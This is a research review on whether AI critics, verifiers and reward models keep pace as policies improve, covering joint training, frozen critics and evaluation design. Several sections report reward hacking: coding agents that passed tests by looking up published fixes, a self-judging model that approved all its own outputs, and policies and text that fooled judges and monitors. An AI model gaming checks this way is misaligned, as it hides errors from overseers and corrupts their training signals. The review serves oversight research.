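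Tests with inserted errors don't rely on an incomplete list of known errors, but their scores can be a poor guide to how well a model finds natural errors. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.847 on artificial errors and 0.066 on real code changes. In the CriticGPT study, however, the bugs that contractors inserted were more severe than the natural errors and harder for people to find.

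Another option is to use the defects that users encounter after release. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the chance that the next defect a user encounters will be one nobody has seen before. The estimate is the number of defects seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If users have reported 100 encounters and 5 defects appear only once among them, the estimate is 5%. On average it is slightly too high, which is the safer direction. The method doesn't rely on reviewers, but it requires users to notice the defects. The count may therefore miss a bug that makes a program return a wrong number without warning, or a security flaw that only an attacker would look for.

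The most direct check is to have experts examine a random sample of the work that a critic approved, but the sample must grow as errors get rarer. In the example with the weak policy, 60 of the 820 unflagged changes are faulty, so auditors would need to examine about 137 to find ten missed errors. With the strong policy and its subtler errors, 14 of 945 are faulty, so they would need to examine about 675. If each change took 50 minutes, as long as CriticGPT's contractors took on a short answer, this second audit would take more than 560 hours. The auditors would also miss some of the errors.

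## Do critics trained on weaker models' mistakes miss stronger models' mistakes?

Training can make a critic much better, as it did for CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on errors that people had inserted. But a critic trained on one set of mistakes may not catch others. If a weak policy often miscopies numbers, for example, a critic can do well in training by comparing the numbers in each line with those in the line before. That check doesn't help when a stronger policy copies its numbers correctly but forgets a case in a proof.

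Critics trained on a weaker model's mistakes may learn to find mainly the kinds of errors in their training data. If stronger models make different kinds, the critics would catch a smaller share of those models' errors. Alternatively, practice on a weak model's mistakes may teach a general skill, such as checking whether each step follows from the last, that works on any model.

Even if recall does fall, the cause may be that the critic lacks the ability to understand a stronger policy's mistakes, rather than that its training is outdated. Zhou and colleagues saw recall fall in general-purpose models that had no special training on any one policy's errors. Developers need to know which problem they have, because new training examples fix outdated training, but a critic that lacks the ability has to be replaced with a more capable one.

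### What a clean test needs

A test of whether recall falls has to keep the critic and the problems the same and change only the model being reviewed. One model scored lower as a critic on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, but this doesn't show whether recall falls, because the problems and the grading standard changed too.

Finding out why recall falls also requires a second critic with the same base model and the same amount and quality of training, but trained on the stronger policy's errors. In this invented example, each cell gives a critic's error recall, and false alarms stay constant.

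| | Weak policy's errors | Strong policy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic trained on the weak policy's errors** | 70% | 40% |
| **Critic trained on the strong policy's errors** | 60% | 45% |

The first critic loses 30 points when the policy changes. Training on the new policy's errors recovers only 5 of those points, so most of the loss comes from errors too hard for a critic of this ability. If the critic trained on the new errors scored 65% instead of 45%, that training would recover 25 of the 30 points, and outdated training would be the main cause of the loss.

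Much of the evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution but don't explain any errors. Researchers often test them by having a policy write several solutions to each problem and checking how often the highest-scoring one is correct. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

### The same reward model with two policies

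*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) came close to the first half of this test. In this study, Qwen's developers had their 7- and 72-billion-parameter models each write eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks. Reward models of the same two sizes then chose among the solutions.

| How the answer was chosen | 7-billion policy | 72-billion policy |
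|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| 7-billion reward model | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| 72-billion reward model | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Perfect choice among the eight | 74.7% | 77.5% |

The small reward model beat majority voting by 1.4 points on the weaker policy but lost to it by 0.3 points on the stronger one. Outdated training probably doesn't explain the loss, because the training data already included solutions from 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the large reward model, which had the same kind of training, still beat majority voting on the stronger policy. This suggests that the small model wasn't capable enough.

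The average overstates the problem, though. On the stronger policy, the small reward model still beat the vote on five of the seven benchmarks. Its large loss was on MMLU STEM, which has multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, where it scored 76.4% against the vote's 84.9%. Without that benchmark, its advantage over voting is about 1.5 points on the weaker policy and 1.0 on the stronger one, a small decline.

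The subject matter alone can't explain the result on MMLU STEM, because the same reward model slightly beat the vote there when the small policy wrote the answers. The large policy probably has factual knowledge that the small reward model lacks. A larger reward model cut the loss there from 8.5 points to 2.6. On the other six benchmarks, the two reward models were about equally useful to the large policy.

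### Reward models paired with unfamiliar policies

Training a new reward model for every policy is expensive, so developers often reuse an existing one. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by pairing several published reward models with policies from the Llama and Qwen families. In their searches, the policy proposed several next steps, the reward model kept the most promising, and the policy continued from those.

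The Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow reward models were trained on solutions from older Mistral and DeepSeek models. When they guided Llama-3.1-8B's search on a set of competition problems, accuracy was lower than with majority voting. With reward models from Skywork and Qwen, accuracy kept improving as the search grew. Liu and colleagues concluded that reward models generalize poorly across policies. A bad score is especially harmful during a search because the policy builds on whichever step the reward model selects. The weaker reward models were generally better at choosing among finished solutions.

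But the reward models differed in more than the age of their training data. Skywork and Qwen started from base models that specialize in mathematics, and Qwen's developers had also removed many wrong labels. Qwen's reward models worked well with the Llama policy even though they were trained on Qwen solutions, which goes against the hypothesis.

A comparison within the RLHFlow project better isolates the effect of the training data. The project trained two reward models from the same base model, one on a Mistral model's solutions and the other on a DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek solutions averaged 333 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 237 for the Mistral solutions. With the same policy and search budget, the DeepSeek-trained reward model led to solutions with nearly twice as many tokens. In one case, the Mistral-trained reward model gave high scores to short responses that led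 to wrong answers, while the DeepSeek-trained one guided the policy to the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues suspect that each reward model was biased toward solutions of the length it was trained on. If so, a reward model can become less accurate even when a new policy makes familiar mistakes, because the new policy writes longer or shorter solutions.

They also found that search helped strong policies less. With a setup tuned to each policy, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 76.4% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 83.8% to 91.8% for the largest. They report these as gains of 142% and 9.5%, but the large model had few errors to remove. Search eliminated about two thirds of the small model's errors and about half of the large model's, a much smaller difference than the reported gains suggest. Some of the remaining problems may have had no correct solution to select.

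### Old mistakes with good labels

How people or programs label the errors may matter more than which model made them. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on four datasets and measured how well each version found the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

| Source of the solutions | How steps were labelled | Solutions | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mistral model | repeated completion | 440,000 | 28.9 |
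| Qwen models | repeated completion | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Qwen models | judgement by a larger Qwen model | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 | judgement by people | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Repeated completion labels a step by having a model continue the solution from it eight times. The step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the known answer. This produces many wrong labels, because a model can recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

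The best results came from the smallest dataset, PRM800K. The version trained on it did best on three of ProcessBench's four sets of problems, including the two hardest, although PRM800K contains no problems from those two. PRM800K's solutions came from a base version of GPT-4, meaning one without the training that turns a model into a chatbot (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*). Some of the solutions in ProcessBench came from Qwen models, so if matching the policy mattered most, the datasets of Qwen solutions should have had the advantage.

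Zhang and colleagues trained their final 7-billion-parameter reward model on Qwen solutions for which repeated completion and the larger model located the error in the same place. It scored 73.5, well above the version trained on PRM800K. Human labels on the Qwen solutions might have worked better still, so the older mistakes in PRM800K aren't necessarily as useful as new ones.

The same experiments show that counting correct final answers is an unreliable way to measure how well a reward model finds errors. The version trained on PRM800K was much better at locating errors than the one trained on Qwen solutions with completion labels, but slightly worse at choosing among eight solutions, with 64.9% correct compared with 65.9%. A reward model that detects a faulty step may reject a solution whose final answer is right, which lowers its score. A reward model may therefore help a stronger policy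 get more answers right and still miss that policy's errors.

### Judging coding agents

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) compares ways of choosing the best of a coding agent's eight attempts at fixing a real software problem. One is SWE-RM, a model trained mainly on runs by Qwen 3 Coder to predict whether an attempt will succeed. Another is the paper's own method, CER, which uses a model to write new judging criteria for each task.

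| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen 3.6 27B | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 64.5% | 58.6% |
| SWE-RM | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| CER | 71.4% | 67.6% |

SWE-RM trailed CER by 3.8 points on the Qwen policy and by 6.0 on Nvidia's Nemotron. Yao and colleagues consider this consistent with a shift away from the policy and software setup SWE-RM was trained on. The evidence is thin, because SWE-RM beat random choice by about 3 points on both policies, and the gap was larger on Nemotron because CER helped more there. Nemotron was the weaker policy on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a policy improves.

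A second experiment is more relevant. CER's judge also uses notes about which evidence to trust, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after analyzing past runs that the judge had ranked incorrectly. Each policy model judged its own attempts, normally with notes from its own runs, but Yao and colleagues swapped the notes between models on 100 tasks.

When the judge had notes from Qwen's own runs, the Qwen attempts it selected succeeded 73–76% of the time, depending on how much of each run it saw. With notes from the weaker model, Nemotron, the rate fell to 67–70%, below the 71–73% achieved with no notes. Nemotron, however, gained 1 or 2 points from Qwen's notes. Lessons from the weaker model's runs therefore made the judge worse at judging the stronger model, as the hypothesis predicts.

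This result is limited by its small sample of 100 tasks, where each percentage point is a single task. The judge read the notes but wasn't trained on them, so a trained critic might respond differently. The notes also corrected mistakes Nemotron made as a judge, and Qwen may never have made some of them.

### Freezing a critic while the policy trains

A policy changes throughout reinforcement learning, so a critic could go out of date within a single training run. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ECHO, a system that normally trains the policy and the critic together. The agents worked in four text-based environments: a simulated shopping site (WebShop), a household with chores (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) and a search tool for answering questions (DeepSearch).

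Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy attempts a task and receives a score from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight separate critiques.
3. The policy tries again eight times, using a different critique each time.
4. The policy learns from the retries that scored best, and the critic learns from the critiques that led to the biggest improvements.

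To see whether failures changed during training, Li and colleagues ran three versions of the policy from each of the early, middle and late phases on the same test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of every failed attempt. Another model converted the diagnoses into numbers that represent their meaning, and the team used these to plot similar diagnoses close together.

On WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures formed fairly compact clusters that moved from phase to phase. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the failures were more spread out and overlapped more between phases, so some errors persisted. The densest areas still moved.

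The maps support the idea that failures drift, but they don't measure how much, because this kind of map can distort distances. Some of the movement could also come from a change in which tasks the policy fails. Once a policy has learned the easy tasks, its remaining failures come from harder ones, and their diagnoses would look different even if the policy still made the same mistakes on those tasks as before.

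Li and colleagues then froze the critic and repeated the training. The table compares the final scores with those from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, used without a critic.

| Policy and environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
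| Qwen3-4B, DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSearch | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

Training with the updated critic beat training with the frozen critic in every comparison, by 1 to 14 points. The difference was largest on SciWorld, where training with the frozen critic was 9 to 11 points worse than training with no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that the frozen critic gave irrelevant advice and the policy followed it too closely. On the other tasks, the frozen critic was usually better than no critic, and on DeepSearch it raised the smaller policy's score by 7 points.

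The experiment doesn't show that the frozen critic became outdated. By default, the critic starts as the same model as the policy, and Li and colleagues describe no critic training before the freeze. So the frozen critic had apparently never been trained to criticize attempts in these environments, while the updated critic was trained throughout. The updated critic would probably have done better even if the policy's errors had never changed. A cleaner test would train the policy and critic together for a while, freeze a copy of the critic, and compare the copy with the updated critic as the policy kept learning.

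The training curves suggest that a frozen critic goes out of date, but they don't settle the matter. On WebShop, the run with the frozen critic did well early on, then slowed and fell behind. We would expect that if the critic was going out of date, but also if the critic it was compared with simply kept improving. On DeepSearch, ECHO improved rapidly from the start. Li and colleagues think its critic quickly learned to correct mistakes in the format of answers, a benefit of training that has little to do with drift.

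### What ECHO's critic learns to do

ECHO gives the critic more credit for improving an attempt that is already good. If the first attempt scores s₀ and the retry scores s₁, the critic's reward is

reward = ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1)).

A retry that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of ln(0.20 / 0.15), or about 0.29, while one that raises a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns ln(1.00 / 0.95), or about 0.05. Both add 0.05 to the score, but the first closes half of the gap to a perfect score and the second only about 6%. The added 0.1 keeps the reward finite when a retry gets a perfect score.

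The reward is meant to train the critic to keep finding small remaining flaws as the policy approaches a perfect score. When Li and colleagues rewarded the plain difference in scores instead, final results on WebShop and SciWorld fell by 2 to 4 points.

However, the formula may not work quite as the paper describes. Before updating the critic, ECHO normalizes the rewards within each group of eight critiques of the same attempt. If this includes dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, as GRPO usually does, most of the difference between 0.29 and 0.05 cancels out. The critic would still get extra reward for the best retries within a group, but not much more for critiquing good attempts than bad ones.

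The reward also differs from what we would want for an error-finding critic, because ECHO's critic earns it when the retry scores higher, whether or not the critic correctly identified what went wrong. The critic sees the official score and must accept it as correct, so it never has to decide whether an attempt contains an error. It is also told to give one or two general suggestions and not to refer to specific passages.

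Some indirect evidence suggests that the critic's diagnoses became more precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 13% of the critiques on WebShop as fine-grained early in training and 42% late, and the share on SciWorld rose from 10% to 47%. Gemini also judged that retries increasingly fixed the problem the critique had named. But a policy can fix the named problem even if something else caused the failure, so neither result measures how well the critic locates errors.

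The critiques remained useful as the policy improved. Late in training on WebShop, retries with a critique scored 7.5 points higher than first attempts, while retries without one scored 0.2 points higher. Some of the critiques' benefit could come from the scoring rules, which the critic receives and can pass on in its advice. Repeating this measurement with the frozen critic at each phase would show more directly whether its advice lost value.

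### Evidence that critics do transfer

Sun and colleagues tested a related question, whether a critic trained on easy problems can judge solutions to hard ones. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They then used the reward models to weight the votes for different answers, including on levels 4 and 5. Weighted voting beat ordinary majority voting, and its advantage was larger on the harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also improved the answers of a 34-billion-parameter policy.

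The result held for code too. A reward model trained on introductory programming problems chose among 16 programs that a 34-billion-parameter policy wrote for each harder problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%.

The reward models were less useful for training policies than for choosing among finished answers. In the best case, training with them raised accuracy on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on hard problems only from 14.9% to 16.0%. With one training method, adding hard problems that only the reward model could score cut accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

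These experiments varied the difficulty of the problems, not the strength of the policy. In the PRM800K experiments, the reward models even learned from GPT-4's solutions and then reviewed those of much weaker Llemma models. The experiments show that checking skills can extend to harder problems, but leave open whether training on a weak model's mistakes is enough to catch a strong model's.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models trained on easy questions achieved 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard questions would have given, although the benefit may shrink when the difficulty gap is large. Similar caution applies here, because these models answered questions themselves and did not look for errors in other models' work.

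More direct evidence comes from *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), which rewarded critics when their critiques led to better revisions. Compared with revising without a critique, Llama-3-70B revised its answers more successfully with help from these critics and less successfully with help from critics trained by a different method. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker critic raised a stronger model's score on competition mathematics from 71.7% to 75.0%.

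Revisions can improve even when the critic misses the error, because stronger policies are also better at using critiques. A vague objection may be enough to make a strong policy recheck its work and find the mistake itself. The critic's error recall could therefore fall as policies improve, even while its critiques continue to improve revisions.

Some mistakes seem to carry over from weak models to strong ones. *CritICL* (2026) describes a method that collects critiques of a small model's wrong answers and shows the most relevant ones to another model before it attempts a new problem. These critiques helped more than generic critiques or the small model's wrong answers alone, which suggests the two models fail in some of the same ways.

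This contrasts with Yao and colleagues' result, in which notes from a weaker model's runs did harm, possibly because the two kinds of text have different uses. A warning about a mistake that the stronger model no longer makes does little harm, but a misleading rule about which evidence to trust can make a judge prefer the wrong attempt.

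## Can critics keep up if they are trained alongside the policy?

If a critic goes out of date as the policy changes, developers can keep training it. In joint training, they update the critic and the policy in turn:

1. Collect new outputs from the current policy.
2. Label the errors in those outputs.
3. Train the critic on the labels.
4. Train the policy, using the critic's judgments as all or part of its reward.
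5. Return to step 1 with the improved policy.

Step 2 is the bottleneck because someone has to find the errors that the old critic missed. Suppose the new outputs contain 100 errors and the old critic finds 70. If developers use the old critic's findings as training labels, the other 30 errors will be marked correct, and the updated critic will learn to approve them.

A changing policy is less of an obstacle in theory. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a verifier can learn even when the reasoning it sees depends on its own earlier decisions. With such a verifier, a generator with only a modest chance of getting each step right can produce correct solutions with high probability. But the proof assumes an oracle that labels steps correctly, and developers don't have one for subtle errors.

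### Updated and frozen verifiers

The ECHO experiment compared frozen and updated critics mainly by the policy's final scores. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) also tracked the verifier's verdicts in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They trained one model to solve problems and verify solutions, without an answer key. When most of the model's answers to a problem agreed, the researchers treated the majority answer as correct and trained the verifier on it. When the answers varied widely, the verifier helped choose which answer to treat as correct.

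In a second run, the team froze the verifier. Its verdicts became less accurate as the policy changed, while the jointly trained verifier's became more accurate. This is more direct evidence that frozen verifiers fall behind, but it concerns verdicts, not the location of errors. The share of correct verdicts can also change just because the policy gets more answers right. And if the policy makes the same mistake nearly every time, majority voting labels that mistake as correct.

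A frozen critic can still be useful for a while. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a verifier, froze it, and then trained a generator to revise its answers using the verifier's feedback. Accuracy after the last revision rose by 33% in relative terms. Accuracy on first attempts rose by about 30%, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving that generator. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so the generator, unlike a policy rewarded for its critic's approval, gained nothing by getting a wrong answer past the verifier.

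### DeepSeekMath-V2: more computation for labelling

Proofs have no short final answer to compare with a key, so the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to judge them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of model-written proofs, and the team rewarded the verifier for matching them:

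reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

With this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns the maximum even if it invented the flaw. The team therefore had experts grade some of the verifier's critiques and used the grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing flaws lowered the reward.

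The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the team had just trained the verifier to get high ratings from it. The ratings also measure precision more than error recall, because they are mainly based on whether the reported problems are real.

In each iteration, the team improved the verifier, then used its scores to train a proof generator. As the generator improved, people needed more time to label its errors, which were becoming subtler. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

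1. Run the verifier many times on the same proof.
2. When a run reports problems, have the meta-verifier assess the report several times, and accept the report if most assessments confirm it.
3. Take the lowest score that any run gave. If enough of the reports with that score were accepted, use it as the label.
4. If no run found a confirmed problem, label the proof as correct.
5. Discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

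This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two iterations, and the team says its checks showed good agreement with experts.

The method relies on a reported flaw being easier to check than to find. If one run finds a flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 runs, the chance that at least one finds a given flaw is 88% if a single run finds it 10% of the time, and 18% if a single run finds it 1% of the time. The chance stays at zero for a flaw that the verifier never finds. Requiring several confirmed reports lowers the first two figures.

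Extra computation can therefore turn a critic's occasional successes into training data, from which the next critic may learn to find the same kind of error in a single run. But it can't reveal errors in the critic's blind spots, and step 4 labels proofs with those errors as correct. Barkallah and colleagues' repeated reviews of research papers suggest that these blind spots may be large.

The final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, the team started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the proofs for both competitions, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on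 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs.

These results mostly measure proof writing, but they include some evidence about finding errors. Proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. However, only four of the 24 problems from the Olympiad, the Putnam and a Chinese competition were not fully solved. Shao and colleagues don't report what share of known errors each successive verifier caught, so we can't tell whether error recall kept up with the generator.

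### Rewarding critiques for better revisions

Developers don't have to label errors if they judge a critique by its effect on the policy's next draft. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tried this on creative writing and research reports. The policy wrote a response, the critic wrote four critiques of it, and the policy revised the response separately for each critique. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each critique from 1 to 10 based on whether it named a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice and whether that aspect of the response improved.

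The team trained the critic on these scores and trained the policy to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. Both models started as Qwen3-8B. The table shows the policy's scores on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks.

| Source of the critiques used to train the policy | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without critic training | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, trained once | 75.96 |
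| 8B critic, updated over three rounds | 76.72 |

In a blind comparison on 49 prompts, people preferred the three-round version's response 36 times and the single-round version's 5 times. The updated critic may not explain the whole difference, because the three-round policy also learned from revisions of its own latest responses, while the single-round policy learned only from revisions of the original model's responses. Three rounds of policy training with a frozen critic would separate the two effects.

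In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether critics transfer between policies. They trained three critics from the same starting model with the same budget, each to help a different policy, then used each to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised the model's score by 3.6 points, the one trained for the smaller Qwen3-4B by 2.8, and the one trained for the still smaller Llama-3.2-3B by 2.3. The critics trained for weaker policies thus provided most but not all of the benefit, although the Llama comparison also involves a different model family.

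These scores all measure the quality of the writing. To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the team had the original policy revise its drafts with and without them. Its score rose by 2.8 points with the trained critic's advice, by 1.0 with no critique and by 0.6 with a critique of some other response, so the critic's advice was specific to the draft. But the team had no list of known flaws to check the critiques against. A critique that led the policy to fix one weakness could therefore earn a high score even if it missed three worse ones.

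The method also moves the labelling problem to the judge, gpt-oss-120b, which never changes. If the judge can't recognize a weakness, the critic gets little credit for finding it. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120b for 89.5% of a sample of prompts, so the scores don't just reflect one model's preferences, but both models could miss the same weaknesses.

The effects of this kind of reward are easier to see in mathematics, where researchers know which answers are right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that critics rewarded only through revisions became either too cautious, leaving wrong answers unchanged, or too aggressive, leading the policy to change right answers to wrong ones. As the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, they got worse at judging the other.

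Xi and colleagues solved this by first rewarding only correct verdicts, then adding a reward for good revisions. With a 3-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the resulting critic's verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best alternative. The revised answers differed much less in accuracy, at 48.6% and 46.1%. A large improvement in recognizing errors can therefore look small in a study that reports only final performance, and a large decline could be missed just as easily.

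Critics trained with revision-based rewards can also locate errors well. *RefCritic* (2025) describes critics trained with two rewards, one of them based on revisions. Two versions, trained without labels for individual steps, averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench. That test uses a fixed set of old solutions, so the scores don't show whether the critics would keep pace with a changing policy.

### Copying the policy into the critic's role

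If better solvers are also better judges, developers could update the critic by replacing it with the latest policy. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. For each question, the policy writes eight answers, each with its reasoning, and the critic compares them in pairs. The policy earns one reward for choosing the right answer and another for reasoning that wins these comparisons.

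Every 200 training steps, the current policy takes over as critic unless its accuracy has dropped. Nobody labels errors in the reasoning, and the critic gets no separate training in judging. The team also tried other intervals, and the table gives each resulting policy's accuracy on 1,000 test questions.

| Critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| A different model, frozen | 75.1% |
| Policy copied every 50 steps | 74.6% |
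| Policy copied every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Policy copied every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Policy copied every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Policy copied every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

Fan and colleagues think that frequent copying makes the reward unstable, while infrequent copying lets the critic fall behind. The figures fit that explanation, but the best and worst results differ by only 15 questions, and the team ran each version once. The frozen critic was also a different model, so its lower score may have little to do with being frozen.

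Almost all of AudioRSI's evidence is about final performance. It checked the critic's judgments on only four pairs of answers, and three human annotators agreed with the critic each time. Four pairs are too few to show whether the critic found more errors after each copy. There is reason to doubt that it did, since Lu and colleagues found that better solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

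AudioRSI's design does protect against one serious failure, in which a model raises its reward by approving all its own responses. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained a single model to write responses and judge them, using its own approval as the reward. The reward rose, but the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, apparently because it had learned to approve everything. AudioRSI's critic stays fixed between copies and compares answers with one another. If it called every comparison a tie, all eight answers would get the same reward for their reasoning, and the policy would gain nothing. Part of the reward also comes from the answer key, independent of the critic.

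### Must every fixed reward fail?

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as policies improve, so verification has to evolve with the policy. Any test or judge captures only part of what people want. As a policy is trained to score well, it finds more ways to satisfy the test or judge without doing what people want, which is known as reward hacking.

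The team's main evidence comes from coding agents that fix bugs in real software. Agents earned a reward if their code passed a set of tests, but some passed by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. The team added a monitor that examined each agent's actions and penalized suspicious ones. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts, and the team added them to the monitor's list of known shortcuts.

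When the model was trained without the monitor, over a quarter of attempts passed the tests but were flagged when the team applied the monitor afterwards. With the monitor in training, fewer than one in a hundred attempts passed and were flagged. The share of attempts that passed without a flag rose from about 40% to about 60%. In the unmonitored run, this share fell sharply late in training, even though the overall pass rate could stay high.

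This is good evidence that one fixed reward became less reliable as one policy trained against it. It is weaker evidence that updating the monitor helped, because the team didn't compare the updated monitor with one whose list stayed the same. The same monitor also defined which successes counted as clean, so a new shortcut it didn't detect would have counted as clean.

Another experiment by the Qwen team suggests that a better fixed reward can sometimes be enough. When AI judges scored web pages from screenshots and code, the policy learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. This didn't happen with a judge that saw the pages being operated in a browser. The team lists evolving its evaluation agent together with the policy as future work, so its experiments support the general claim without establishing it.

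The claim is also too broad. A program that checks every clause of a 3-SAT answer will be right however capable the policy becomes. The policy may eventually solve every formula in the training set, but the same program can check its answers to harder ones. The claim is more plausible for work whose requirements nobody has fully written down. Formal proofs are an intermediate case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

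The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about how arbitrary programs behave. But an updated verifier is an algorithm too, so the theorem limits it just as much.

### When a policy learns what the critic misses

Training a policy on a critic's approval has the same problem as training it on human ratings, because neither penalizes errors that go unnoticed. In this invented example, a critic reviews 1,000 outputs before and after the policy trains against it. The last two rows show alternative outcomes.

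| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Training removes errors the critic catches | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Training also adds errors the critic misses | 10 | 200 | 5% |

In the second row, the policy has only improved, but recall collapses because the remaining errors are the ones the critic could never find. In the third, four times as many errors get past the critic as before. For example, if skipping a difficult case makes a proof look cleaner and the critic doesn't notice the gap, training will make such gaps more common. Recall falls in both rows, so evaluators also need to count the errors that the critic misses.

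Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that how often a checker is wrong matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger its mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. But in one controlled experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The policy trained against it got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

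A study of medical answers found a less obvious failure. It tracked the criteria that a judge newly credited the policy with meeting as training went on. With a weak judge, the share of these credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%, but there was no such trend with a strong judge.

Updating the critic can fix the weaknesses that developers know about. In another study in the review, researchers found short pieces of text that made a judge approve wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. The judge's false approvals had caused eight training collapses, and retraining prevented all of them. But a new search found other text that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

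### What a separate evaluation can detect

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. If the critic's approval keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the critic. The instruction-following test in *Soft-SVeRL* revealed this kind of failure.

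Finding out whether a jointly trained critic keeps pace takes a little more work. Developers could save the critic and the policy at the start and end of training, then have experts label errors in a random sample of both policies' outputs, including outputs that the critics approved. Running each critic on both samples would answer separate questions:

- The old critic's recall on the new outputs shows how far a frozen critic would have fallen behind.
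- The new critic's recall on the new outputs shows how much of that loss joint training recovered.
- The new critic's recall on the old outputs shows whether it has forgotten how to find earlier errors.

False alarms need the same comparison. Developers also have to keep the experts' labels out of training, or the test will stop being independent.

A separate evaluator helps only if it can detect errors that the critic misses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against reasoning models learned to produce outputs that also fooled the "gold" judge meant to check them. Experts, tests that run the code, and deliberately inserted errors are safer checks because they don't depend on another model's judgment.

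Even a perfect evaluator may detect the damage without preventing it if developers consult it only occasionally. In controlled experiments with an exploitable checker, substituting a trusted reward on every tenth training step turned some permanent stalls into delays. Researchers had to use the trusted reward on every second step to prevent the worst collapses.

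## Does critique-based oversight still work when the critic is weaker than the policy?

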